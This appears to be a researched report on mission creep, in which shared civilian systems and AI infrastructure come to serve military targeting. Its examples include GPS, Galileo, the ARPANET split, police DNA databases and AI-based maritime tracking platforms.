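# Mission creep from civilian to military uses of shared AI infrastructure

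## What mission creep means and what a shared AI system is made of

Mission creep is the gradual extension of a system beyond the purpose for which people set it up or accepted it. For years Britain helped the United States locate ships suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that the US Coast Guard could stop them and detain their crews. In September 2025 the US military began destroying such boats and killing the people aboard. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reports that British officials then stopped sending the intelligence because they feared it would help select targets. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, called the report "false" without saying why, in a reply quoted in Just Security's legal analysis of the strikes, *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*.

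The Caribbean case concerns shared intelligence, but shared AI systems can also shift from civilian to military use. A shared AI system consists of data, models, computing and access rules that several organisations or states share, for instance to keep ships safe, map flood damage or do research. Journalists first used the phrase "mission creep" in 1993, when writing about the United Nations peacekeeping mission in Somalia, and it later spread from military operations to other fields. Academic writers on technology usually say "function creep".

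### Koops's definition

The fullest analysis of the concept is *The concept of function creep* (2021), by Bert-Jaap Koops, a scholar of law and technology at Tilburg University. Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" to criticise new technology, yet nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

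Under this definition, the change has to affect the system's proper activity, meaning what the system is there to do. A ship-tracking service that adds receivers and covers more ocean is doing more of the same. The change also has to be transformative, a difference in kind, as when that service begins to supply positions for attacks. "Imperceptibly" means that people see each step but take it for an ordinary extension, so nobody treats the sum of the steps as something new. As a result, nobody has yet had to defend the change, which makes it contestable.

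Innovation also changes what systems do, but Koops distinguishes it from creep by whether the change is acknowledged. People call a change creep when it worries them in itself and those responsible have not recognised it as a transformation that calls for discussion. The word is pejorative, but people use it to demand a debate. That debate could end with everyone accepting the new function, so creep in this sense can turn out to be justified.

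*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of AI in American welfare offices, reads Koops more strictly, describing creep as expansion "without an explicit decision". That reading would exclude many military cases, since armed forces seldom gain access to a civilian system without someone's signed approval. Koops's own wording does not require that reading. An official can deliberately decide on a change while the people who rely on the system still believe that nothing important has happened. The study also distinguishes creep from drift, in which a system keeps its overall role but leans increasingly toward one side of it.

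Arif Kornweitz, who studies AI ethics and humanitarian work, makes a sharper objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, rejecting the idea that mission creep is an exception. Kornweitz argues that engineers build face recognition and similar systems so that others can repurpose them, and that calling each repurposing an anomaly credits designers with control they never had. Kornweitz also asks who gets to define a system's original purpose.

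His main example is the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. The agency announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with defence and intelligence customers, to streamline its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would punish them as suppliers of data to American agencies. The World Food Programme said Palantir had no access to SCOPE data. Koops's definition does not cover the case because the system's activity had not changed, but the mere possibility of another use was enough to put aid workers at risk.

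The definition largely holds even though repurposing is common, because a change can be both routine and unacknowledged. It is harder to say who sets the purpose. Somebody has to define a system's "proper activity", and a founding charter may define it differently from what the people who contributed data had in mind. Mission creep therefore has to include departures from the purpose for which people accepted a system, as well as from the one for which its founders set it up.

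### What drives it

Some writers attribute mission creep to the technology itself. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) associates this view with Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner. On this view, a technology has its own momentum and spreads until something resists it, so only the obstacles need explaining. Winner's idea of "reverse adaptation" offers a mechanism, which a university course note, *function creep*, describes as people adjusting their ends to fit the means they have. For example, an agency that can recognise any vessel starts to want every vessel recognised.

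Bøge and Lauritsen summarise 2009 work on forensic DNA databases by Johanne Yttri Dahl and Ann Rudinow Sætnan, who attributed mission creep to inventive users, technologies open to more than one interpretation, and a moral climate that shifts once a system is in place.

Bøge and Lauritsen tested these accounts against the history of the Danish police DNA database. The Danish parliament set it up in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson, and in six years of debate nobody had mentioned burglary. That autumn the police on Bornholm were facing a wave of burglaries. Burglars tended to leave cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles behind, and a new laboratory technique could extract DNA from saliva, where the old one had needed visible blood or semen. The law barred the police from registering identified burglars but let them store unidentified traces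 from any crime scene. Early in 2001 the database linked one man to four such traces, and he eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. By 2004 unidentified burglary profiles outnumbered all the others combined. In 2005, after the practice had become normal, parliament changed the law to let the police register burglars and most other offenders.

The new technique was necessary here, but so were a police force with a problem to solve and a gap in the law. Bøge and Lauritsen conclude that creep happens when people align such elements, which can be hard work. Their second story is an example of that difficulty. In 2005 seven European states agreed at Prüm, in Germany, to connect their police DNA databases, and the network was due to be running across the EU by August 2011. Five years after that deadline, it was only partly working. Some governments could not find majorities to adapt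 their laws, DNA profiles from different countries overlapped too little to compare safely, and replacing home-grown software was slow and expensive. Two stories about one police database cannot settle a general question, but they suggest that shared systems deserve attention because common formats and interfaces remove the kind of friction that held up the Prüm network.

Emergencies can also contribute to mission creep. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Markus Naarttijärvi, Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces Swedish surveillance law over several decades. A 1973 act allowed Sweden to tap the phones of alleged members of terrorist organisations whom it wanted to deport but could not lawfully send home, even without suspicion of a specific crime. It usually affected no more than three people a year. Inquiries in 1988 and 1989 rejected wider powers. In 2007, after the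 attacks of 11 September 2001 and the bombings in Madrid and London, Sweden passed a much wider act, and the government cited the 1973 act as proof that the new powers were not unprecedented. Phone-tapping was already available before the attacks, so technology alone does not explain the timing of the expansion.

Technology helped hide the change. Swedish lawmakers kept repeating an old assessment that call records were far less sensitive than the content of calls, although the records had expanded from the numbers dialled on a landline to the minute-by-minute location of a mobile phone.

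Policy-making may also encourage creep without any emergency. De Vries (2011) argues in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* ("How likely is function creep?") that officials tend to apply existing policy instruments to purposes nobody originally intended, and that this tendency is inherent in how policy develops. Budgets can also encourage creep, because extending an existing system often costs less than building another, though cost can also stall an extension, as with the Prüm network.

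### What mission creep is not

A system is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military ends. Dual use makes mission creep possible but is not itself mission creep. A model that finds tents in satellite images is dual-use from the day its developers finish it, but if only relief agencies ever run it, no mission creep has occurred.

Open military procurement is a separate case. When an army openly orders a targeting system, the purpose is military from the start. The difficult cases arise when an army openly buys access to a service that others built for civilian use. Buyer and seller both know what the contract is for, but the researchers, hospitals or data contributors who also depend on the service may have accepted it on other terms. Mission creep concerns what happened to those terms.

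Systems also move from military to civilian use, as the American satellite navigation system GPS did, and limits can weaken in that direction too. In 2008 Sweden let its defence signals-intelligence agency collect traffic from cables crossing the border to counter foreign threats. After a public outcry, the government barred the police from directing the collection. In 2013 it gave that power to the security service and a national police department. In 2019 it dropped a rule that had kept them from receiving reports on matters already under criminal investigation. Naarttijärvi classes this as a "safeguard rollback", in which the stated aim stays much the same while the protections weaken.

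### The four layers of a shared AI system

The data layer includes satellite images, the labels people attach to them, and records such as the positions ships broadcast over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system introduced for safety. Data moves to military use when an armed force obtains a copy or a live feed and uses it in its own operations. The data itself need not change. Just Security points out that if a boat's location is shared with the United States for drug enforcement, the United States could also use it to strike the boat.

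A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training. They give the model an example, measure how far its answer is from the right one, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of new examples to fit it to a new task. A model that can already pick out shapes and shadows in satellite images needs far fewer pictures of armoured vehicles to learn to find them than a new model would. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and answer customers' requests, so they can monitor use and refuse requests. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and cannot take back downloaded copies. A model moves to military use when an armed force runs it on military material or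 fine-tunes it for a military task.

The same model can be good enough for one purpose and dangerous for another. Kornweitz gives the example of a model that finds most tents in satellite images and so lets relief workers estimate the population of a camp. Suppose the camp has 1,000 tents and the model marks 1,000 objects, 900 of them tents and 100 of them sheds or trucks, so that it also misses 100 tents. Its precision, the share of marks that are correct, is 0.9, and so is its recall, the share of real tents that it finds. Engineers often combine the two in an F-score:

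F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.9

The count of tents is exactly right because the false marks and missed tents cancel out, but one in ten marks is not on a tent. A model like this can become unfit for a new use, such as locating individual tents, without any change to its weights.

The computing and services layer consists of data centres, the cloud accounts through which customers rent them, and the software and support staff that come with the accounts. It moves to military use when an armed force runs its own work there or when the provider's engineers help it do so.

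The rules are the charters, data-sharing agreements, licences and usage policies (a provider's terms on what customers may do with its service). Some contain a peaceful-purposes clause, which limits an organisation or system to peaceful or civilian ends. Some apply purpose limitation, which forbids using data for ends incompatible with those it was collected for. The people in charge can loosen the rules by deleting a limit, reinterpreting it or no longer enforcing it. They may also have left a gap from the start, as the Danish parliament did.

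One layer can move toward military use without the others. An armed force can use the data without the model, and a provider can relax its rules long before it has any military customers. A rule change is therefore evidence that military use is now allowed, but showing that it has happened requires separate evidence.

### Where a civilian system can enter targeting

Targeting is the military process of finding, identifying, choosing and striking a target, then assessing the result. Commanders often go back a step when new information arrives. The last column of the table lists possible openings.

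| Step | What the military does | Where a civilian system could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Notices a person, vehicle, vessel or building of possible interest | Ship tracking, or models that detect objects in satellite images |
| Identifying | Works out who or what it is and keeps track of it | Ship registers, phone records, face recognition |
| Choosing | Decides whether to attack and by what means, and checks the law | Software that ranks candidates, language models that summarise reports |
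| Striking | Directs a weapon to the target | Satellite navigation, weather forecasts, commercial communications |
| Assessing | Establishes what the attack did and whether to repeat it | Damage-mapping models made for earthquakes and floods |

When forces choose a target, their legal check includes determining whether the object is a military objective, meaning one they may lawfully attack under the law of armed conflict.

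A coast guard that wants to arrest a smuggler has to find and identify the boat, and so does a military that wants to strike it. They differ only in what they do next, so a system built for finding things can serve either without alteration. For the same reason, whoever supplies the boat's position may have no say in the decision to fire and still have made the strike possible.

### Five questions for any case

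Five questions make it possible to compare cases that differ in technology and in politics:

1. What was the stated purpose?
2. Who agreed to it?
3. What changed?
4. Who decided on the change?
5. Were the other users asked?

Mission creep is clearest when something has changed and the people who accepted the original purpose had no chance to object. If the stated purpose included military use from the start, there is no mission creep. If nothing has changed, there is at most dual use. If something changed and the other users knowingly agreed, they have openly renegotiated the purpose.

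The Danish database fits that last description. Parliament approved it for fighting a few serious crimes, a local police force used it against burglars, and legislators approved the wider use more than four years later.

The Caribbean case is less complete. The stated purpose was to stop boats and arrest crews, and partner states agreed to it by working through a joint task force in Florida. The US government then decided to strike such boats. At least one partner answered the fifth question without waiting to be asked. Canada, Bertrand reports, made clear to Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes. The third question is only half answered. The change in American policy is on record, but Bertrand's account of the British decision describes a fear about what the United States might do with the intelligence and identifies no strike that relied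 on British information.

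## How GPS, Galileo and the internet came to serve civilian and military users

The US Department of Defense paid for GPS and for the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. Civilians later became the large majority of users of both GPS and the internet, so these systems moved in the opposite direction from the mission creep this report examines. Galileo, the European Union's counterpart to GPS, is the only one of the three that began as a civilian project.

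GPS, Galileo and the internet each had to serve civilian and military users with different needs, and officials argued for decades over how to do it. They tried deliberately degrading the signal for unauthorized users, giving each group its own signal, and putting each group on its own network.

### A military system with an open signal

GPS satellites broadcast the time and details of their orbits. A receiver uses the delay in each signal to work out its distance from that satellite, and with at least four satellites it can calculate its position and set its own clock. Receivers send nothing back, so the operators cannot tell who is listening. The satellites send open signals that anyone can use and encrypted signals for the US military and others who hold the codes.

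The Pentagon memo that set up the GPS programme in April 1973 required its designers to consider civilian needs, and in 1981 the Defense Department announced that civilians would have access. A popular account instead dates civilian GPS to September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet military sites, and killed all 269 people aboard. Two weeks later the White House announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it was ready. Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, disputes that account. He reports that, apart from a press release, no record exists of any policy change in 1983, though former officials remember people citing the announcement for years in arguments over civilian use. Military use of GPS is not mission creep, because it was the main purpose from the start.

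The military still worried that an enemy could exploit the full accuracy of the open signal. The satellites therefore added a random error to it, called Selective Availability, which military receivers could remove.

In the 1991 Gulf War, this arrangement worked against the army it was meant to protect. The Pentagon bought more than 10,000 small receivers from commercial makers, according to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995), and many soldiers brought their own or got one from their families. These receivers used the open signal, so the Pentagon switched Selective Availability off during the war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*. Experts at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, thought relying on commercial equipment was a bad idea for both security and accuracy.

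### How much accuracy civilians lost

A receiver's distance measurements always contain some error, which engineers call the range error. How far this shifts the calculated position depends on where the satellites stand. If they are spread widely across the sky, the damage is small, and if they are bunched together, the same range error pushes the position much further out. A geometry factor expresses this effect. As GPS World explains, the official standard multiplies the two:

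position error ≈ range error × geometry factor

The range error here is a standard deviation, which measures the error's typical size. The horizontal error is less than twice the result about 95% of the time.

Assuming a geometry factor of 1.5, a range error of 32 m with Selective Availability on gives 2 × 1.5 × 32 = 96 m. With it off, a range error of 7 m gives 2 × 1.5 × 7 = 21 m. Both results are close to the official figures. The *Standard Positioning Service Performance Specification* (1995) specified a horizontal error for civilians of no more than 100 m 95% of the time and no more than 300 m 99.99% of the time. A government page, *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, gives accuracy as "within 100 meters" before the change and "within 20 meters" after.

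The National Academies reached the same starting point from different inputs. Their 1995 table lists the sources of range error for a typical civilian receiver: 24.0 m from Selective Availability, 7.0 m from the ionosphere (a layer of the upper atmosphere that delays radio signals), 3.6 m from the satellites' clocks and orbit data, and smaller amounts from the lower atmosphere, the receiver itself and reflected signals. Because independent errors partly cancel, engineers add their squares and take the square root of the sum, which gives 25.3 m. Multiplying by a geometry factor of 2.0 and applying the usual doubling gives a position error of 101.2 m.

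The same table can be used to estimate civilian accuracy without the deliberate error. Removing the 24.0 m leaves a range error of about 8.1 m, which gives a position error of about 33 m with the Academies' poorer satellite geometry or 24 m with a geometry factor of 1.5. Forecasts at the time were more optimistic. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) gave an accuracy of 12 m for 95% of the time and 6 m for half of the time.

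Most of the remaining error came from the ionosphere, which had little effect on military receivers. They could receive two frequencies, which the ionosphere delays by different amounts, and calculate the delay from the difference. The Academies put their total range error at 4.1 m. The military thus kept an advantage without degrading other users' signals.

The formula fits the years before 2000 better than the years since because it assumes that errors are random, as those from Selective Availability were by design. According to GPS World, steadier atmospheric delays now outweigh random scatter, so a model that assumes random error needs checking against measurements.

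### Why Washington gave up the limit

The limit had a technical weakness, because receivers near each other suffer almost the same error at the same moment. A receiver at a surveyed point can measure that error by comparing its calculated position with its true one, and its operator can then broadcast corrections to receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, known as differential GPS. The Department of Transportation set up another, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which sent corrections from geostationary satellites to make air navigation safer. Weeden observes that one federal agency was running a programme to undo another agency's programme. The Defense Department regarded WAAS as a threat to national security.

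After nearly a year of argument between agencies, President Clinton issued the first national GPS policy in March 1996. The White House announced that it intended to end Selective Availability "within a decade", leaving the armed forces time to prepare. The policy also directed the Pentagon to develop other ways to deny GPS to an enemy, and created a board chaired jointly by the Defense and Transportation departments to give civilian users a say. But the Pentagon kept control of the budget, which limited civilian influence, and civilian agencies complained that it moved slowly on decisions it did not like.

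In the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), Lane, the president's science adviser, said that GPS had far more civilian users than military ones. James Baker, who ran the federal weather and ocean agency, said at the same briefing that the market for GPS products was worth billions of dollars and doubling every two or three years. The deliberate error therefore cost more people more money each year, while the correction services made it less useful against anyone who could receive them.

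The Pentagon wanted a replacement for Selective Availability before ending it. In December 1998 Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defense responsible, asked the Joint Staff to plan its end. He received their report in February 2000, just after a final test had convinced the department that it could block GPS in one region. Money refused to describe the method but said that the military could, for example, deny the signal in the Balkans without people in Berlin or Athens noticing. On 1 May 2000 Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that the degradation would stop at midnight, citing the forecast in threat assessments of "minimal impact on national security".

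The switch-off came six years before the deadline, and accounts differ on why. Money said the only obstacle had been the need for a way to deny the signal to an enemy. He denied that the motive was an international radio conference due to open the following week, and Baker played down competition from foreign systems. Weeden links the early date to foreign competition, above all from Galileo. The two explanations are compatible, since a successful test made an early end possible and rivalry gave Washington a reason to want one.

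After the US government stopped deliberately adding error to civilian GPS signals in 2000, at first only policy kept it from doing so again. In September 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the ability to add the error. *Selective Availability*, an official GPS page, describes this as making the 2000 decision permanent.

Regional denial also created risks for civilian users. It is most effective if the military has a signal that still works when the open one doesn't, so the United States developed one called M-code. Other countries also separated their military signals from their civilian ones, and they placed the civilian signals close together in frequency so that a single cheap receiver could use several systems. As a result, Weeden points out, an attacker can jam all the civilian signals at once without disrupting the military ones. Other states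 have learned to do this and to transmit false signals, known as spoofing. A 2024 report by OpsGroup, an association of people who work in flight operations, found that such interference was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia.

### Civilian receivers in weapons

Physical evidence from Ukraine shows that civilian navigation parts are used in war. CBS News reported that the navigation module of an Orlan-10, a Russian drone, held a chip from the Swiss company u-blox, of a kind also found in phones, tablets and cars. The chip received signals from GLONASS, Russia's counterpart to GPS. GLONASS began as a Soviet military project in the 1970s. Ukrainian officials also showed CBS evidence of similar components from two American companies, Maxim and Microchip, in Russian drones and in Iranian ones that Russia had modified.

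u-blox has acknowledged that certain of its modules turned up in Russian reconnaissance drones and in Iranian drones that the Russian military used. The company has prohibited the use of its products in weapons since 2002, including in systems that identify targets, and it binds its distributors by contract to the same rule. The ban did not keep the modules out of the drones. Parts in wreckage document military use, but they do not establish who sold them to Russia or whether the seller knew.

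The larger strike drones rely on more specialised equipment. The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, mostly flies to coordinates that its crew programs before launch, so losing satellite navigation could spoil the attack. Its antennas combine several receiving elements to suppress jamming from particular directions. According to Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026), two commercial brands, Harxon and NavX, account for most of the satellite-navigation equipment in Geran debris. Harxon is a Chinese manufacturer that still does business in Western markets. American export rules restrict the sale of civilian GPS receivers that resist jamming, and Weeden criticises these rules for leaving ordinary users exposed. The debris suggests that such rules do little to stop a large state with a foreign supplier from getting jam-resistant equipment.

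Russia also makes its own navigation equipment. In November 2025 Ukraine struck a factory in Cheboksary that produced receivers for Shahed drones and Kalibr cruise missiles, according to GPS World's *GLONASS receiver factory targeted by Ukraine*. Russian weapons therefore do not depend wholly on consumer chips. The civilian market supplies cheap parts in quantity, and open signals reach every receiver, whoever made it.

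### Galileo and the meaning of "civil control"

The American policy of 1996 was also meant to discourage other countries from building their own systems by making GPS free and accurate, so that the world would go on relying on a system the US military controlled. European governments had already explored a share in GPS and an international alternative, but Washington had blocked both. The European Union started Galileo in 1999, and American attempts to talk it out of the project only strengthened support for Galileo.

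In their conclusions of December 2004, published by Times Higher Education, European ministers called Galileo "a civil programme under civil control", a description that set it apart from GPS, and set conditions for any change to that principle. The European Space Agency, whose founding convention limits it to peaceful purposes, helped to develop the system. Yet the five services the ministers listed included an encrypted signal for governments, the Public Regulated Service (PRS). It was to be protected against jamming and resembled the military GPS signal in many respects. Each member state could choose whether to use it, and the users would pay its running costs.

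The term "civil control" specifies who runs a system but not who may use it, and much of the later dispute arose from that omission.

Britain read the principle strictly and insisted on a ban on all military use. The United States objected to European planners' intention to place the PRS on top of M-code, which they thought would prevent American forces from jamming the European signal without jamming their own. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to several European defence ministers asking for help changing the plan. Some agreed with him, but they had no say because transport officials were in charge, which shows how literally the EU took civilian control at that stage. A 2004 agreement moved the PRS so that it no longer directly overlapped M-code.

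An early study of Galileo by the EU Institute for Security Studies treated the system's military potential as something to plan for. It recommended a clear chain of command and proposed limiting the Public Regulated Service (PRS), Galileo's encrypted signal, to security and defence purposes. The practical argument for planning openly is that if governments are going to use an encrypted signal in a crisis, they need to decide in advance who gives the orders. A strict ban on military use would have made a clearer promise to the public, but it would have denied European forces an alternative to GPS, which the United States controls.

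The proposal to ban military use failed. Transport ministers met in Luxembourg in October 2006 and asked the European Commission to keep refining the rules of access to the PRS. Stephen Ladyman, the British minister present, repeated afterwards that Galileo was a civil programme under civil control but, SpaceNews noted, said nothing more about a ban. The head of the security unit at Galileo's supervisory agency later told SpaceNews that governments would have near-complete autonomy in how they used the signal. The European Union's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) states that the PRS serves "government-authorised users" with sensitive applications, a phrase that covers both fire brigades and artillery units.

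Galileo did keep one form of civilian control, because civilian institutions oversee access to its Public Regulated Service (PRS), whereas defence officials control access to the encrypted GPS signals. Inside GNSS's *Civil Galileo System Poses New Options for Secure Services* presents this difference as an opportunity to serve users whom a defence ministry would turn away.

Galileo's military users became more prominent once its satellites were working. Inside GNSS's *European Space Sector Gets Defensive* argued that, with the system paid for, officials no longer needed to soothe Europeans' anti-military feelings by calling it purely civilian. In February 2021 a group of member states launched a defence project called GEODE ("Galileo for EU Defence"). Military Technology (2021) called the PRS "key to full strategic and tactical military use" of Galileo and expected armed forces to fit it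 to vehicles, ships and aircraft.

Of the three systems, Galileo comes closest to mission creep. Its official description stayed the same while its expected users changed, much as Koops's definition requires. The fit is imperfect because the encrypted service, the PRS, was in the plans early and governments fought over it in public. Ministers agreed to the change, but citizens who had accepted a civilian project had less chance to object. The evidence also concerns permission and preparation for military use, and none of these accounts describes a strike that relied on the PRS.

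### The ARPANET splits in two

The Defense Department's research agency, then called ARPA, started the ARPANET in 1969 to test a new way of sending data in small packets over shared lines. Researchers also used it as a working network, and the armed forces later began to use it for their daily business. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, the network had become so busy by 1983 that the department moved operational military traffic to a separate network, MILNET.

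*DoD Network Newsletter No. 23* (Feinler, 1983) published the letter that announced the change. In it, Colonel Heidi Heiden argued that separation would better protect the military computers and return the ARPANET "to its original purpose as a small experimental research network". The second reason amounts to a complaint about mission creep within a single department, because operational use had begun to crowd out the experiments for which ARPA built the network.

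Laying new lines took time, so the engineers first divided the network in software. They reprogrammed the packet switches to sort every computer into two groups, and computers in one group could no longer connect directly to those in the other. The Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 27* (1983) set the date for 4 October 1983 and warned that there would be no exemptions. Engineers at the network's control centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the change at noon that day, according to NetForecast's *Fortieth Anniversary of an Internet Milestone and Our Founder Was There!* (2023). The physical separation was due in early 1984. The older network had just over 100 nodes at the time, and *The ARPANET and the DARPA Internet*, written a few years later, forecast that MILNET alone would pass 250 within a year.

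Four connections, called "mail bridges", still linked the two networks. Email could cross them freely, but file transfers and remote logins could cross only between pairs of computers that had permission. A military site that wanted more protection could join a closed group whose members exchanged only email with anyone outside it.

In August 1986 an intruder broke into the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a civilian research centre in California, and used it to reach American military networks. There he exploited flaws in operating systems and browsed sensitive databases. Stoll's *Stalking the Wily Hacker* describes how the laboratory's staff let him continue, printed out every session and spent nearly a year tracing the connection to Germany.

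Two years later a self-copying program, or worm, spread through the research networks and tested how well the separation worked. According to the timetable in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), the worm reached a computer at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at 11.45 p.m. on 2 November. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail bridges almost twelve hours later, at 11.30 the next morning, and reopened them at 11 a.m. on 4 November. GAO reports that the worm affected sites on MILNET but never reached classified systems, which had no physical connection to either network. Closing the bridges stopped more copies from crossing, but sites that cut themselves off found it harder to receive the repairs that university programmers were posting online.

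### Military traffic on commercial networks today

The American armed forces now share far more communications infrastructure with civilians than they did through the mail bridges. CSIS's *Risk Beneath the Waves* reports that subsea cables carry more than 95% of international communications. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) that the US government is "heavily reliant on commercial submarine cables", and an expert interviewed by The Cipher Brief said that these cables also carry defence and intelligence traffic. None of these sources gives the military share of cable traffic. Encryption can keep the contents of traffic private, but a damaged cable interrupts service for both military and civilian users.

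The Pentagon is again building a network for itself, this time in orbit and from a commercial design. The plan was first called MILNET, like the network of 1983, and early descriptions called for more than 480 government-owned, contractor-operated satellites (DefenseScoop, 2026). In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX $2.29 billion to deliver a working prototype by the end of 2027. *SpaceX wins $2.29B to speed Space Force's LEO communications backbone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the prototype will use Starshield, a military version of the satellites that provide the company's Starlink internet service. The wider network will combine military and commercial satellites. The military satellites and access to them are separate, but they have the same design and manufacturer as the commercial ones.

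### What each kind of separation protects

Of these measures, only Selective Availability reduced what outsiders could do with a shared system, and it became less effective as outsiders found other information to correct the signal. Rules that delay or blur satellite images face the same difficulty, because a buyer may find another supplier. Limiting quality also affects everyone who uses the open service, which included American soldiers in 1991 and, by 2000, millions of customers whom the government wanted to please.

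Separate civilian and military signals let the United States leave the open signal at full strength and still be sure of its own military signal. But the open signal that guides a delivery van also reaches a drone, and the operators can deny it to the drone only by denying it to every van in the area.

Separate networks give finer control to their operators, who can close connections and refuse permissions. That control depends on noticing a problem in time, and in 1988 the worm infected the first military computer long before anyone closed the bridges between the networks. GAO records complete protection only for the classified systems, which had no bridges and so gave up the benefits of sharing.

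The owners of GPS and the ARPANET designed these measures to protect military users from outsiders. Only Galileo's founders promised a civilian system, and they did so in a description of the programme, with no technical feature to enforce it. The encryption on the PRS keeps out people without government authorisation, but governments can authorise soldiers to use it.

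## Ship tracking and the choice of targets at sea

A ship fitted with the Automatic Identification System (AIS) gets its position from satellite navigation and broadcasts it by radio to everyone in range, including any attackers. Governments introduced AIS to prevent collisions. Coast guards, navies, charities and companies have since combined the broadcasts with satellite images and AI to work out which vessels are where at sea and what they are doing, which is known as maritime domain awareness.

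### From a radio signal to a patrol boat

Each ship sends short VHF radio messages with its position, speed, heading and a unique identity number, according to ESA's *Satellite Automatic Identification System (SAT-AIS)*. Shore stations can't receive these messages once a ship sails out of radio range, so in the mid-2000s engineers began planning to put AIS receivers on satellites, which can follow ships across the open ocean.

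AIS relies on crews to report their positions honestly. The US Maritime Administration describes it as open, unencrypted and unprotected. A crew can switch the transmitter off or feed it false coordinates, so that a ship in one ocean appears to be anchored off a distant coast. International rules require AIS only on passenger ships and larger vessels, and many small fishing boats and speedboats never transmit.

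Satellites fill part of the gap. Radar satellites send out pulses and record the echoes, so they can find a ship at night and through cloud. Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky but show more of the ship's shape. Others detect ships' lights at night, or radio emissions from ships that have switched off AIS. But coverage is patchy. Adler, a guest on The International Risk Podcast, pointed out that imaging satellites pass over any one place only briefly and that many turn their cameras off over the ocean to recharge their batteries.

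A model trained on labelled images then marks everything that looks like a vessel, and software compares each mark with the AIS messages from the same place and time. A matching message identifies the vessel, and the software lists any vessel without one as a "dark vessel". The last message may be older than the picture. A ship making 15 knots travels more than 4 km in ten minutes, so a position that old will be wrong by that distance unless the software projects the ship's course forward. Other programs look for patterns of movement, such as two vessels lying side by side far from port, which may be transferring cargo.

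The next step, which the trade calls fusion, puts all the data on one map. Strategic Analysis Australia's *AI revolutionises maritime intelligence* lists the usual sources: AIS, coastal radar, aircraft, satellites, ship registries, port intelligence and reports from shipping companies. Users can also set rules, such as one that triggers an alert whenever a vessel enters a marine reserve.

Kongsberg Satellite Services, a Norwegian company that receives and distributes satellite data, needs about 15 minutes from collecting data to delivering an alert and wants to get below five by 2030, according to Seed Daily. In 15 minutes, a speedboat doing 40 knots travels ten nautical miles (about 18.5 km). A coast guard can use the alert to decide where to start looking, but an aircraft, drone or ship has to find the boat again.

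Finally, a duty officer decides whether to send a patrol boat, whose crew would board the ship and examine its papers and hold. Before that inspection, the officer has only inferences from marks, tracks and records.

### Skylight, SeaVision and IORIS

Three platforms offer governments most of these steps ready-made. Christian Schultheiss, a researcher at a Max Planck Institute for international law, examined them in the journal *International Affairs*. The table draws on ENSURE's *Supplemental Materials*, which he compiled mainly from the platforms' own websites.

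| | Skylight | SeaVision | IORIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2019 | 2012 | 2018 |
| Who built or hosts it | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit | US Department of Transportation and US Navy | CRIMARIO, a project funded by the EU |
| Who uses it | Governments and conservation groups; over 100 partners in 42 countries | Armed forces, police, border, port and fisheries agencies; 3,000 people from 120 countries | Navies, coast guards, port and fisheries agencies; over 100 agencies in more than 50 countries |
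| What for | Detecting vessels and suspicious behaviour | One map from many sources, with alerts that users define | Sharing information and coordinating operations |
| Automated detection | Its own | Its own anomaly detection, plus Skylight's | Skylight's |

In *Satellites, AI and information-sharing platforms for the maritime domain*, Schultheiss (2026) asks whether these technologies have revolutionised maritime security and finds that they contribute in four ways. The platforms have become indispensable sources of information, and they connect agencies that can then work out which of them is able to respond. They also help navies reach a government with the legal right to act. On the high seas, normally only the state where a ship is registered may board it, so a navy that spots a suspect often has no such right. Fourth, the platforms bring together the information, a capable force and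 the legal power to use it. Schultheiss also finds limits, which he attributes to the way people and machines work together.

His list of operations that used IORIS gives examples of these contributions. In February 2025 the Yemeni coast guard raised an alert on the platform about the vessel *Al-Najma No. 481*, where armed robbers were holding the crew hostage. The EU's naval force off Somalia intervened and the crew went free. In the same month customs officers in the French territory of New Caledonia seized nearly 76 tons of smuggled cigarettes from a freighter that French and Australian agencies had watched through IORIS. Colombia's armed forces used it in late 2024 to coordinate a 45-day operation against drug trafficking with 125 agencies from 62 countries. In 2023 the EU force used it to monitor ships carrying food aid to Somalia.

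These reports come from CRIMARIO, which has an interest in showing that its product works, and they include no failures. They do show that the platform's users meant their work to end in an arrest, a seizure or a rescue.

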